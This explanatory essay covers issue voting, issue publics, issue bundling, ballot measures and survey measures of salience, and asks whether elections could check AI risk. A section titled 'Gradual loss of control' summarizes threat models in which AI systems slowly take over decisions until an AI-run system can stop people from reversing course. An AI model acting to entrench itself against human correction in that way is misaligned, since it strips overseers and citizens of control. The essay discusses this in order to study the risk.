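# How much technology policy and AI risk matter to voters when they choose candidates

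## What it takes for an issue to affect a vote

Issue voting means choosing a candidate because of that candidate's position or record on an issue. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about how common it is, mostly using evidence from American presidential elections. *Issue Salience and Party Choice* (RePass, 1971) summarized the early studies, in which party loyalty, attitudes toward the candidates and very broad matters such as war or prosperity seemed to drive the result, and specific policies to count for little. Technology policy and worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have to compete with those influences. Worry about AI can be widespread and sincere without changing any election result.

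Having an opinion on an issue, caring about it and voting on it are separate things. A woman who tells a pollster that the government should regulate AI more strictly has an opinion. If she also follows the subject in the news and argues about it with friends, the issue is salient to her, meaning that it matters to her whichever side she takes. It may still not change her vote. The two candidates may agree about AI, she may not know their positions, or she may care more about rent and have to choose between the candidates on all their positions at once.

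The salience of an issue can change quickly. In 1960, when interviewers asked Americans to name the country's most important problems in their own words, racial problems and civil rights made up 6 percent of the problems people ranked first. In 1964, with a somewhat different wording, the figure was 21 percent. These figures measure attention to the issue and combine supporters and opponents of civil rights. RePass, who compiled them, thought that people respond mainly to current news and to a president's open support for a bill, and that parties have only limited influence over which issues matter to the public.

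### The conditions for issue voting

*The American Voter* (1960), by Campbell, Converse, Miller and Stokes, sets out the classic conditions for an issue to affect a person's vote. The person must know of the issue in some form, feel at least a minimum of intensity about it, and see one party as closer to their own view than the other. Someone who knows of an issue but hardly cares about it will vote on other matters. Someone who cares but sees no difference between the parties cannot express that concern by choosing between them.

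Few people met all these conditions on any given issue. RePass reports that on each of the sixteen issues in *The American Voter*, between 18 and 36 percent of the public had an opinion, perceived what the government was doing and saw a difference between the parties. Even that count is generous, because it includes people who had an opinion but didn't feel strongly about it.

Whether an issue affects a vote also depends on the candidates. Meier and Campbell (1979), in *Issue Voting*, give a longer list of conditions, the first of which is that the candidates take different positions. The issue must also be salient to voters, who must have a real position on it, perceive the candidates' positions correctly, and vote for the candidate they prefer on the issues. Finally, voters must have formed their view on the issue before choosing a candidate. Otherwise, a person who likes a candidate for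 other reasons and then adopts the candidate's opinions would look like an issue voter.

Meier and Campbell applied the list to registered voters around Syracuse, New York, during the 1972 presidential campaign, interviewing 626 people three times each about eleven issues. They counted the people who found an issue salient, stayed on the same side of it from one interview to the next, placed both candidates correctly and saw some difference between them. On average, 21.2 percent of people met all four conditions for an issue. The share was highest for the Vietnam War, at 36.8 percent, and lowest for political corruption, at 6.8 percent, even though Watergate was already in the news. No candidate openly favors corruption. When Meier and Campbell required the highest rating of importance, an almost unchanged view, certainty about where the candidates stood, and candidates on opposite sides,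 the average fell to 2.7 percent.

The same people look much less apathetic when all eleven issues are considered together. About 81 percent of the sample passed the looser test on at least one issue, typically on two or three, and about 22 percent passed the strict test on at least one. The sample came from one metropolitan area during a campaign that Meier and Campbell considered unusually rich in issues, so these percentages are probably higher than in an ordinary election.

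Whether the issue came first is harder to settle. In Syracuse, a person's earlier choice of candidate predicted later agreement on issues more strongly than agreement predicted later choice, which looks like rationalization. Meier and Campbell pointed out that a voter who decided early on the issues, then kept learning facts in the candidate's favor, would produce the same pattern. Their better evidence comes from people who were still undecided in September. Of these, 55 percent later voted in line with the issue preferences they had expressed then, 30 percent voted against them and 15 percent stayed home. Among those who voted, the ratio was slightly under two to one, compared with the even split expected by chance. Issues therefore had some effect on votes, but less than the raw match between opinions and votes (86 percent by November) would suggest.

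### Issue publics

Political scientists call the minority of citizens who care strongly about a particular issue and follow it an issue public. The idea comes from *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) and began with a puzzle in survey data. Interviewers asked the same people the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and many of the answers changed. People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers just as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been slowly changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor.

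Converse could plausibly explain this pattern only by assuming that some people never change their views and the rest answer at random. The data fitted this model almost perfectly when people were asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The fit was a little weaker on the other questions, where a small group may really have changed their minds. To check whether bad questions were to blame instead, Converse looked separately at people who had brought up a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the same questions were much steadier, nearly as steady as party loyalty.

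None of the eight issue publics that Converse could sketch from these data included a clear majority of the electorate, and the smallest, on power and housing, included less than 20 percent. They also overlapped only loosely. One man followed racial policy and had no settled views on anything else, while his neighbor cared about foreign aid. Converse argued that a controversy has political effects, including changed votes, only among the members of its issue public. On this account, a poll showing 70 percent support for a measure mixes people who might act on their answer with a larger number who had scarcely thought about the matter before the interview.

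*Government policy and citizen passion* (Krosnick, 1990) describes issue publics, the groups of people who consider a particular policy issue personally important. Members think about the issue often, see rival candidates as further apart on it, and base their preference between presidential candidates partly on it. Their views on it also resist change. Self-interest, group identity and cherished values determine which issues become this important to a person, and most Americans belong to very few issue publics.

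A small issue public can therefore outweigh a large majority that cares little. Suppose 90 percent of voters favor a rule by three to one but never choose a candidate because of it, while the other 10 percent care a great deal and oppose it by four to one. If a quarter of those who care switch candidates because of the rule, the candidate who opposes it gains 2 points from the rule's opponents and loses half a point from its supporters. That net gain of 1.5 points comes entirely from the rival, so the margin shifts by 3 points toward the candidate who opposes the rule, even though about seven in ten voters favor it.

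An issue can affect a result by tipping some people who were close to undecided, so it does not need single-issue voters, who choose on one issue alone. But the issue public must lean one way, since the votes of an evenly divided one cancel out, and its members must not all support the same party already. A shift of 3 points does not change who wins a safe seat, though politicians may respond anyway. Converse counted letters to newspapers among the effects of a controversy, and thought that in ordinary democratic politics leaders' perception of the numbers matters more than the actual numbers. Zaller revised an earlier theory in which political leaders largely shape what the public tells pollsters, and listed issue publics among the kinds of opinion that leaders cannot easily shape.

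Later tests cast doubt on part of this account. Leeper and Robison (2020), in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, analyzed the American National Election Studies, the main academic series of US election surveys, from 1980 to 2008. If Krosnick was right, closeness to a candidate on an issue should predict the vote better among people who call that issue important. The difference was in that direction in 36 of 48 comparisons, but it was statistically significant in only 8. On average, the influence of closeness was only about 5 percentage points greater for those who rated the issue highly. Leeper and Robison then asked a national sample to choose between invented candidates with randomly assigned parties and positions on five issues, so that respondents could not have adopted their opinions from a candidate they already liked. Again, rated importance made no consistent difference.

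An issue may fail to affect votes partly because people who care about it don't learn more about where the candidates stand. Robison's *Does Issue Importance Predict Learning about Candidates?* followed a panel of voters through the 2008 campaign and checked whether they could place Barack Obama to the left of John McCain on a range of policies. In 36 of 38 tests, people who had rated an issue important did no better than the rest, after accounting for factors such as general political knowledge.

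Robison does not reject the theory on the basis of these results, for what seems a good reason. Ratings of importance bunch near the top of the scale. Respondents give up nothing by calling an issue important, and some probably do it because they think a political survey calls for it. Using a new way to identify members of issue publics, Ryan and Ehlinger (2023) concluded in *Issue Publics* that these groups exist but are smaller and more particular than scholars had presumed. The number of people who rate an issue "very important" is therefore a poor guide to how many would vote on it, and most likely too high.

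### Gradual loss of control

In a gradual loss of control, AI systems slowly take over decisions until people can no longer correct the course, with no single moment of takeover. Older writing on catastrophic AI risk mostly imagined something sudden. Christiano (2019), an AI safety researcher, wrote in the influential essay *What failure looks like* that the stereotype is a surprise attack by a powerful, malicious system, but that failure would probably not look like this. One danger it describes instead is that machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, which may drift away from what they want.

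A country could take on AI systems the way a company takes on staff. A bank lets one approve small loans, which it does faster and more cheaply than the clerks did. Hospitals use them for scheduling, and a ministry uses them to draft regulations. Each change is useful. Some years later, AI systems supervise other AI systems, the clerks have found other work or none, and the remaining managers judge everything by profits and complaint figures, which look excellent. Then somebody wants to go back. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described the position of people who have delegated their work to 100 billion such "employees". They cannot get the work done any other way, the system as a whole is strong enough to stop them, and almost everyone doing anything in the world, most of them by then AI systems, does not want to go back.

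Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that present trends and incentives alone could erode human influence over a society's main systems to the point of an existential catastrophe, even without a dramatic invention or a hostile machine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the term a little differently, for small disruptions that weaken a society until a critical event sets off the disaster. The difference matters for elections because voters would notice a critical event, but may never have an obvious occasion to object to a process without one.

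Elections look like a possible check on AI partly because a loss of control spread over many years would leave time for several campaigns, while a sudden takeover would leave time for none. Kulveit and colleagues think that prevention would take comprehensive regulation and international coordination, and in a democracy the people with the power to order these measures answer to voters. Unlike an opinion poll, issue voting makes responsiveness by officials "more difficult to avoid", in Meier and Campbell's words, because an official who ignores the issue can lose office over it.

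Christiano's own account shows weaknesses in this check. In *What failure looks like*, people do get richer for a while, and the early stages resemble familiar problems such as corporate lobbying against the public interest. Well-informed people disagree in good faith about whether things are going well. A country that restrains AI falls behind its rivals economically and militarily, so a candidate who proposed doing so would be asking voters to accept visible losses to avoid a danger they could not see. If Christiano is right that the changes eventually become irreversible, votes cast after the harm is obvious would come too late to undo them.

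Voters would therefore have to act early on an issue that many of them knew only from the news. Do any of them already choose candidates because of technology policy or AI? What would have to happen before enough of them chose candidates because of a gradual loss of control?

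## Why a vote for a candidate settles only a few issues

A voter in a congressional election may have views on taxes, abortion, immigration, health care, AI and many other issues, but has only one vote. That vote covers all of the candidate's positions at once, which political scientists call issue bundling. The result is therefore weak evidence of what voters wanted on most issues. Simple arithmetic explains why most issues change few votes, and why a small group can sometimes get its way against a large majority.

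### Adding up the issues

Take a voter choosing between two candidates, A and B. Each issue has a weight, meaning how much this voter cares about it compared with other things. There is also a gap between the candidates on each issue, as the voter sees it. The gap is positive if A is closer to the voter's own view, negative if B is closer, and zero if there is nothing to choose between them. The voter multiplies each weight by its gap, adds up the results, and then adds a number for party loyalty, which is positive for someone attached to A's party:

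score = loyalty + (weight₁ × gap₁) + (weight₂ × gap₂) + … + (weightₙ × gapₙ)

A voter with a positive score votes for A, and a voter with a negative score votes for B. The invented numbers below illustrate this with two neighbors who agree about everything, except that one is loyal to A's party and the other has no party loyalty.

| | Weight | Gap | Loyal voter | Neighbor without a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
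| Party loyalty | | | +3 | 0 |
| Economy | 6 | +0.5 | +3 | +3 |
| Health care | 4 | −0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| AI | 2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Score | | | +2, votes for A | −1, votes for B |

The loyal voter and the neighbor both prefer B on AI and give the issue the same weight, so they would give a pollster the same answers about it. If AI were left out, the loyal voter's score would be +4. Including it lowers the score to +2, which is still a vote for A. AI would need a weight above 4, instead of its current 2, to change that vote. The neighbor's score would be +1 without AI and is −1 with it, so the issue changes the neighbor's vote from A to B.

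An issue therefore changes a person's vote only when it favors one candidate, everything else combined favors the other, and the issue outweighs the rest. A single-issue voter gives one issue so much weight that all the others combined never outweigh it.

Voters don't actually do this calculation, and the terms are less separate than they appear in the formula. A loyal party member may adopt the party's position on AI, which changes the gap. The weights are also hard to observe, because people's own ratings of importance are a poor guide to them.

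The number of candidates partly determines how badly bundling distorts the vote. *Issue-bundling* reports a US survey experiment that kept the candidates' platforms fixed and changed only the number of candidates. People's votes matched their policy preferences more closely when they had four parties to choose from than when they had two. The improvement was much larger for moral questions than for economic ones. A voter with an unusual combination of views is more likely to find a candidate who shares it among four than among two, and most American elections have only two serious candidates.

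### How a minority can outweigh a majority

The same arithmetic applies to a whole electorate. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that 700 of 1,000 voters favor a rule and 300 oppose it. If 1 percent of the supporters and 10 percent of the opponents would switch candidates over it, a candidate who backs the rule gains 7 votes and loses 30, a net loss of 23 even though 70 percent of voters favor the rule. The candidate would break even if about 4.3 percent of supporters were willing to switch, which is less than half the rate among opponents.

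Economists call a policy like this a secondary issue, one that most voters care little about and a small group cares about intensely. *How Elections Matter* (List and Sturm, 2006) argues that single-issue voters give politicians an electoral reason to care about secondary issues too. Many economists had doubted that elections had much influence on such policies, because voters can only keep or replace an officeholder and have little reason to follow decisions that hardly affect them. Lobbying and campaign money seemed a more natural explanation for those decisions. The paper tests for an electoral effect in US states' environmental spending.

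Their test relied on term limits. A governor who can run again has a reason to court single-issue voters, while one in a last permitted term can do as he likes. List and Sturm compared the two kinds of governor in the 48 mainland states from 1970 to 2000. They measured state spending on wildlife, forests, parks and other natural resources, which averaged about $27 a person in 1982–84 dollars. They estimated how many voters cared intensely about the environment from membership in Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation. Membership was small everywhere, ranging from 0.25 percent of the population in Mississippi to just over 2 percent in Vermont.

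In the eight states with the largest environmental group memberships, governors who could not run again spent about 6 percent less on the environment than governors who could. In the other states they spent about 4 percent more. Governors seem to have courted environmentalists in the first group of states and their opponents in the second, and to have stopped when they no longer needed the votes. After a very close election the differences were larger, at about 20 percent less in the first group and about 9 percent more in the second. There was no difference for governors who had won with roughly 65 to 70 percent of the vote.

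Campaign money is an unlikely explanation. In 1998, environmental groups gave a total of $26,856 in the governors' races of the eight "green" states, while electric utilities and the oil and gas industry gave more than $1.9 million.

The finding for the green states is less certain than the rest. No term limit forced a governor out in Vermont, New Hampshire, Connecticut or Massachusetts during those years, so the estimate depends on California, Colorado, Maine and Oregon. When List and Sturm counted the top ten states as green instead of the top eight, the estimated difference from the other states fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant.

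Gun control is a well-known American example of a minority defeating a majority. After a gunman killed twenty children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, polls found that 90 percent of Americans favored wider background checks on gun buyers, but a proposal to expand the checks failed in the Senate the following April. President Obama said it failed because the other 10 percent stay focused on guns at election time.

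Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019), in *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*, turned that explanation into a model and tested it. As in the example of the 1,000 voters, a politician in the model compares the two minorities that care about an issue, multiplying the size of each by how intensely it cares, and can ignore a majority that doesn't care. The model also assumes that voters know more about what a politician did recently than about what happened years ago. A senator who disagrees with a powerful minority can therefore vote his own way early in a term and the minority's way near the end.

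US senators serve six-year terms, and a third of the seats come up for election every two years, so on any given bill some senators will face voters soon and others have years left. Bouton and colleagues compared these groups, and also compared each senator's votes at different points in a term. They used votes that interest groups had listed as important: 15 on guns, 397 on the environment and 51 on abortion and related matters, all before 2013.

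The committed minority on guns favors gun rights, while the committed minority on the environment favors regulation. Abortion has two opposing committed minorities of similar strength. If the theory is right, an approaching election should make Democratic legislators more likely to vote for gun rights and Republican legislators more likely to vote for environmental regulation, but it should not change how legislators in either party vote on abortion.

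Bouton and colleagues found this pattern among U.S. senators. Democrats in the last two years of a term were 7 to 8.5 percentage points more likely to vote for gun rights than other Democratic senators, and about 10 points more likely than they themselves had been earlier. Tom Harkin, a Democrat from Iowa, cast 11 votes on gun bills and sided with gun owners once, in 2008, the only time he voted on guns shortly before facing reelection. Republicans became more likely to cast pro-environment votes near the end of a term, but only by 1.3 to 2.2 points. Votes on abortion did not change in either party. Senators who were retiring or had won their last election by more than about 42 points showed no clear shift.

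The evidence on guns is thin, since it covers only fifteen votes and several of the estimates are weakly significant. Retiring senators showed no clear shift, but they were so few that a real one could easily have been missed. The environmental effect rests on far more data, but it is small, at one or two extra green votes in every hundred that a Republican cast near an election. Bouton and colleagues don't estimate how often such changes decided whether a bill passed. Still, the effects go in the predicted direction in both parties, and the result for abortion is hard to explain by a general drift toward the center before elections.

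The effect also appeared only in states where the committed minority was of middling size. A senator can ignore gun owners or environmentalists for the whole term if there are very few of them. If there are enough of them, a senator who disagrees with them votes their way from the start. So a new issue public might grow for some time before it influenced a senator's votes.

### Separating one issue from the rest

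Single-issue voters avoid the problem of bundling by ignoring a candidate's other positions. Other voters can get around it through ballot measures, on which citizens vote directly and separately from any candidate. *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (Besley and Coate, 2008) shows when initiatives, the measures that citizens themselves put on the ballot, bring policy closer to what most people want.

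In the model in *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives*, two parties disagree about public spending, and most citizens favor a particular regulation. In one version, opponents of the regulation will switch parties over it, while its supporters vote on spending. A party that nominated a supporter of the regulation would lose some of its own voters and attract too few from the other side to make up the loss, so both parties nominate opponents. The proofs in the appendix show that the majority then has no chance of getting its regulation, whichever party wins.

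If citizens can easily propose an initiative, the chance rises above zero, because people can then vote on the regulation without giving up anything on spending. Besley and Coate also found a possible outcome in which both parties switch to nominating supporters of the regulation, since opposing it now does less to win over the minority. If the majority is large enough, nobody proposes an initiative, so the right to propose one can change what candidates offer even when no vote on it takes place.

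Besley and Coate had made a similar argument about the officials who regulate industries such as electricity in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* (2003). They reasoned that when politicians appoint a regulator, regulation becomes one of many issues in the vote for a politician, and few voters choose a politician because of it. The politicians then have an electoral reason to please the industry. When voters elect the regulator directly, the candidates have no other issue to run on, so siding with consumers helps them win.

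Ballot measures may also change which candidates win. In *Direct Democracy and Political Extremism*, Schreiner and Stutzer (2025) assume that people give the most weight to the issues on which their own views are extreme. Their example is a voter whose views are fairly moderate on two of three issues. An equal average of the three views puts the voter at 2 on a scale where zero is the political center, closer to a moderate left-wing candidate than to an extreme right-wing one. Weighting each view by how extreme it is moves the voter to 3.08, which is closer to the extreme candidate. If citizens can decide the most divisive issue in a separate vote, the other two count for more in the choice of candidate, and the voter prefers the moderate one again.

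Schreiner and Stutzer looked for this effect in elections to the lower houses of US state legislatures from 2002 to 2010. Extreme candidates did worse in states where citizens could propose initiatives than in other states. In initiative states, being one standard deviation more extreme than the opponent lowered a candidate's vote share by an additional 1.5 percentage points and the chance of winning by an additional 5.3 points. States with initiatives may differ from the rest in other ways, but the same voters showed no such pattern when they voted for the US House of Representatives on the same day. There is no national initiative that could take an issue out of a federal election.

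Ballot measures let voters decide an issue separately from choosing a candidate, but only about half of US states allow initiatives, and an initiative could not create a national rule on AI. Direct votes on technology policy have included Austria's 1978 referendum on nuclear power and votes on data centers in American towns in 2026.

California's vote on genetically engineered food in November 2012 showed a different limit. Proposition 37 would have required labels on such food and barred producers from marketing it as "natural", with some exemptions. Labeling seemed well suited to an initiative because nearly everybody liked the idea but few people would choose a governor over it. Support in the state began at more than two to one, according to NCC Washington Report's *California Proposition Labeling Genetically Engineered Food Defeated* (2012), and a national poll that March found that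 nine out of ten Americans favored labeling.

Opponents of California's 2012 measure to label genetically modified foods, many of them companies from outside the state, spent $36 million on the campaign, while supporters raised $9.2 million, according to AgroPages' *California rejects proposal to label GMO foods* (2012), published two days after the vote. Support had been above 60 percent in earlier polls but fell sharply in the last month, as food and biotechnology companies broadcast a large number of negative advertisements, according to The Lab World Group's *Bid to Label Biotech Crops Is Defeated in California*. UC Law SF's *Genetically Engineered Foods. Labeling* (2012) gives the final count as 6,442,370 against and 6,088,713 in favor, or 51.4 percent to 48.6. The measure would have passed if about 177,000 of those 12.5 million voters had switched sides.

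The timing suggests that the advertising mattered, though other explanations are possible. People who liked the idea of labels may have disliked the exemptions in this particular law once they heard about them. Either way, many early supporters did not hold their view strongly. A ballot measure lets people vote on one issue by itself, but it doesn't make them care about that issue, and a well-funded campaign can more easily change opinions that people hold lightly. In Besley and Coate's model, when an interest group can spend money on the initiative campaign, the majority's chance of winning depends on that spending as well as on the majority's size.

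Matsusaka, an economist who studies direct democracy, reports that business groups spend far more on ballot measures than anyone else. Yet among all state initiatives from 1904 to 2021, more opposed business than favored it, both on the ballot and among those that passed. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from California that companies simply buy the results they want.

### Why only a few issues lead at a time

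For nearly everything else, citizens have to rely on choosing candidates. Only a few issues at a time matter a lot to many voters, and technology policy has to compete with other issues to be one of them. In Gallup surveys from 2017 that Bouton and colleagues cite, more than 20 percent of Americans named the government or poor leadership as the country's most important problem. About 10 percent named health care and 8 percent immigration. Fewer than 3 percent named the environment, fewer than 2 percent guns and less than half of 1 percent abortion.

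The list is short partly because attention is limited. When more people name health care as the main problem, fewer name something else. Following politics also takes time, and most people have little to gain from spending it on policies that hardly affect them. List and Sturm point out that it can be sensible for voters to stay ignorant of many secondary issues. In the formula, the gap between the candidates on AI is zero for a voter who has never heard where they stand on it.

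Candidates narrow the list of issues further by choosing which ones to campaign on. A campaign can make only so many speeches and advertisements, and voters would remember little from one that covered thirty subjects. *Single-Issue Campaigns and Multidimensional Politics* (Egorov, 2015) treats the choice of subject as a strategic decision because it determines what voters learn about a candidate. A candidate with a good record on the economy and little to say about AI will talk about the economy. The opponent may then have to talk about the economy too, in which case voters hear nothing about AI from either candidate.

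News coverage tends to reinforce this. Schreiner and Stutzer argue that the media have an incentive to give extra coverage to issues many people already feel strongly about, which makes those issues more prominent even for people with moderate views. Parties push issues that divide the other side's supporters. Reporters and campaign managers have little reason to raise an issue on which most people mildly agree, so broad public agreement can keep a subject out of an election.

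### Who decides the issues few voters watch

Governments still decide the issues that elections don't settle. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually wins when the public is not paying attention. His evidence comes mainly from corporate takeover rules in several rich countries. Politicians gain few votes by mastering such a technical subject, so they tend to defer to the managers who know it well and lobby hard. When the public starts to care, politicians can win votes by defying business, and expertise and lobbying matter less. Many questions about AI regulation are at least as technical as takeover law.

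Two decades earlier, Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) gave a reason to doubt that politicians are so free. Arnold argues that members of Congress worry about opinions that voters don't yet hold but might form. Before doing an industry an obscure favor, a cautious member considers how a future opponent could use it in an advertisement. Voters often can't tell how a legislator's work has affected the things they care about, so they judge the recorded vote instead, a point that Bouton and colleagues also take from Arnold.

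The illustration of the 1,000 voters can show how much this fear might matter to a candidate. Backing the rule gained 7 votes and lost 30. Suppose an accident or a scandal before the next election might make 20 percent of the rule's supporters, or 140 people, willing to switch candidates over it, instead of 1 percent. A candidate who cares only about the expected number of votes should back the rule if the chance of such an event is above about 17 percent, and otherwise side with the 300 who oppose it.

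Culpepper and Arnold can therefore both be right, about different issues. Inattention helps business most where a later public outcry is unlikely, or where voters would not know whom to blame for the harm. The studies of governors and senators complicate Culpepper's argument, because a small group of voters seems to have moved politicians on the environment while industry was giving far more money. But those voters already cared about the issue and had organizations supporting them. Neither study tests whether politicians fear a majority that has not yet noticed an issue.

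According to Arnold, that fear is justified only when people notice an effect, can connect it to something the government did, and can see their own representative's part in it. A gradual loss of control to AI would fit these conditions poorly, because it would result from thousands of small decisions, and an opponent would have no single vote to put in an advertisement.

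## How surveys measure the importance of an issue

Politicians and journalists mostly rely on surveys to judge how much voters care about an issue. They want to know how much the issue affects which candidate people choose, but no survey can measure that directly. Pollsters may ask people to name the issues that matter to them, rate an issue, or say whether it affected their vote. Researchers can also infer an issue's effect from real votes or from choices between invented candidates.

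These methods can give very different results. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey by TrueDot.ai about data centers, the large computing facilities that run AI systems. Depending on the question, 57, 33 or 3 percent of voters said data centers mattered to their vote.

### Naming the most important problem

Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, so an issue counts only if it comes to mind without a prompt. Gallup's staff then sort the answers into categories.

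Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) reports on telephone interviews with 1,200 adults in July 2026. People could give more than one answer, and the percentages in its nearly fifty categories add up to 133. The choice of categories affects the ranking. Immigration, at 12 percent, came just ahead of the economy in general and the cost of living, at 11 percent each, but combining those two would have put the economy well ahead. The largest category, the government or poor leadership, is hardly a policy issue, and 38 percent of Democrats chose it compared with 25 percent of Republicans. Like the civil rights figures from the 1960s, the immigration figure combines people on opposite sides of the issue.

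Gallup has no separate category for AI. The closest is "Advancement of computers/technology", which less than half of 1 percent of people mentioned in July. Someone who said AI would take her son's job might be counted under "Unemployment/Jobs" instead, and someone worried about data centers and electricity bills might be counted under the cost of living. Gallup doesn't publish a rule for classifying such answers. The technology figure may therefore miss some people who had AI in mind, but not many of them can have been counted under jobs, since that whole category came to only 1 percent.

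A computer program that sorts survey answers can also miss a new subject. The British Election Study's *coding the single most important issue* describes training a program on answers from earlier studies. The program assigns each new answer a category and a probability that the category is right. "Funding for cancer drugs", for example, belongs under the National Health Service (NHS). If hardly anyone mentioned a subject in the earlier studies, the program has few examples of it to learn from.

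Small percentages are imprecise as well. Suppose 1 percent of a simple random sample of 1,200 people give a certain answer. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 1,200) ≈ 0.0056

or about 0.6 percentage points either way. Gallup's margin is larger because it weights the answers to make the sample match the population in age, race, education and other respects. It reports a margin of 4 points for the whole sample, while the formula gives at most 2.8 points for a simple random sample of that size. Weighting therefore makes the margin about 1.4 times as large, which comes to about 0.8 points for a 1 percent answer.

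In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a table of results over time, the technology category rises from under half a percent in July to 1 percent in August and September. The margin of error for a change between two such polls is about 1 point, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

### Importance and bad news

The word "problem" in the "most important problem" question causes a more basic difficulty. *On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien 2003), a working paper that became a journal article in 2005, argues that the question mixes how much people care about an issue with how badly they think things are going. In Wlezien's model, a person in effect multiplies the two for each issue and names the issue with the largest product.

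A person might give national defense an importance of 9 and the economy an importance of 6. In a quiet year, defense is a problem of size 1 and the economy a problem of size 2. Multiplying importance by problem size gives 9 for defense and 12 for the economy, so this person names the economy. The next year, a foreign threat raises the size of the defense problem to 2. Its product rises to 18, and the person names defense instead. The economy loses a mention even though neither its condition nor its importance to this person has changed.

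Gallup's figures on the economy fit this account. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, 86 percent of Americans named an economic problem and 69 percent rated economic conditions as poor. In January 2020 the figures were 10 percent and 8 percent. Americans are unlikely to have become almost indifferent to their jobs and savings in between.

Wlezien tested the idea on yearly Gallup results from 1973 to 2000, using an index of leading economic indicators to measure economic trouble and Americans' dislike of Russia to measure foreign threats. Together, these two measures accounted for about 73 percent of the variation in mentions of the economy, just under 60 percent for foreign affairs, and about 68 percent for all other subjects. When the economy worsened, mentions of other subjects fell by about as much as mentions of the economy rose.

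Changes in importance could explain at most the remaining variation, and some of that must be sampling error. The exact percentages come from only 28 years of data, but another of Wlezien's tests supports the same conclusion. If mentions measured importance, the public should have reacted more strongly to changes in defense spending when more people were naming defense. Wlezien found no sign of this between 1973 and 1994.

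People can care a great deal about an issue and still not name it when a survey asks for the most important problem, because it is going well or because something else is going worse. Few would name AI while its effects on them were good, however much it might matter to them later.

When asked to name the most important issue, respondents may also name the one that seems to top the national agenda rather than the one that matters most to them. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, concluded that this way of understanding the question is the more common one. In data from the 2005 British Election Study, people often named issues that were prominent in the campaign without knowing much about them or being especially influenced by them when they voted.

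Pollsters in Britain asked about the most important "issue" rather than "problem", but Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that the two wordings produce strikingly similar answers. The open question is best treated as a measure of what is on people's minds. It can show whether AI has entered public discussion, but not how many votes depend on it.

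### Rating each issue

Pollsters can ask people to rate how important a particular issue is. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters, Napolitan News (2026) asked how important candidates' views on data centers would be to their vote. Twenty-six percent said very important, and another 45 percent said somewhat important. Unlike the open question, a rating question gives everyone a chance to consider the issue, including those who would not have thought of it on their own.

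People may be unable to rate an issue's importance accurately, however hard they try. They would need to know what causes their own decisions, and psychologists have found that people often have little access to these causes. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2019) make this argument in *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate* and cite marketing studies in which the weights inferred from people's choices predicted real decisions better than the weights people reported.

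*New Measures of Issue Salience* (Niemi and Bartels, 1985) examined the importance questions that the American National Election Studies introduced in 1979 and 1980. Niemi and Bartels tried several question formats, samples and ways of coding the answers, but the ratings did little or nothing to help explain how people voted.

Leeper and Robison, whose analysis of later American elections found only a slight and inconsistent effect of rated importance, also ran an experiment. In December 2016 they asked Americans for their positions on several issues and how important each issue was to them. About a week later, 743 of them chose one candidate from each of five pairs of invented presidential candidates. The delay made the questions less likely to prompt people to choose based on those issues.

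On immigration, emissions trading and the Trans-Pacific Partnership (a proposed trade agreement), how close a candidate's position was to the respondent's affected the choice about equally, however important respondents rated the issue. On taxing the rich, the effect rose from 9 percentage points at the lowest importance rating to 25 at the highest. On sending ground troops to fight ISIS, it fell from 28 points to 5, but neither change was statistically significant.

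Leeper and Robison also told some respondents that the trade agreement would probably not affect them. They rated the issue as less important, but their opinions about it influenced their choices no less than other respondents' did. An experiment of this size could have missed a moderate effect on any one issue, but together with the election surveys, it makes a large and consistent effect unlikely.

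Some pollsters ask people to choose their top three issues from a list, so that they can't call every issue important. *Measuring What Matters*, published by the British think tank Labour Together, calls this method too rigid and too sensitive to wording. The result depends partly on which issues the pollster puts on the list. An issue that everyone ranked fourth would also score zero, the same as one nobody cared about.

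### Asking whether an issue was a factor

Exit polls interview people who have just voted, so the answers come from actual voters soon after the decision. These polls often ask whether a particular issue was a factor in the vote. But people can say yes to as many issues as they like, including ones they might not have raised themselves.

Surveys from the 2026 midterm elections show how much the wording matters. NBC News asked voters about AI and data centers together, while the AP Voter Poll and TrueDot asked about data centers. TrueDot also randomly split its sample of 1,952 registered voters in half. It asked one half directly how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. All the figures below come from Lundry.

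| Survey | Answer | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News | A crucial or major factor | 56% |
| NBC News | A crucial factor | 23% |
| AP Voter Poll | Crucial | About 25% |
| TrueDot, asked directly | Influenced the vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot, asked yes or no first | Influenced the vote | 33% |
| TrueDot | The most important issue in the vote | 3% |

The two halves of TrueDot's sample differed by 24 points, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low figure, but that doesn't explain a gap between two randomly chosen groups in the same survey. Lundry's explanation is that many people will say an issue mattered somewhat if a pollster asks how much it mattered, and that many will say it didn't matter if given the option. The lower figure isn't necessarily accurate, since some people may say no to avoid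 further questions.

According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), that survey covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. Its sampling error is therefore very small, but a larger sample would not reduce the effect of the question's wording.

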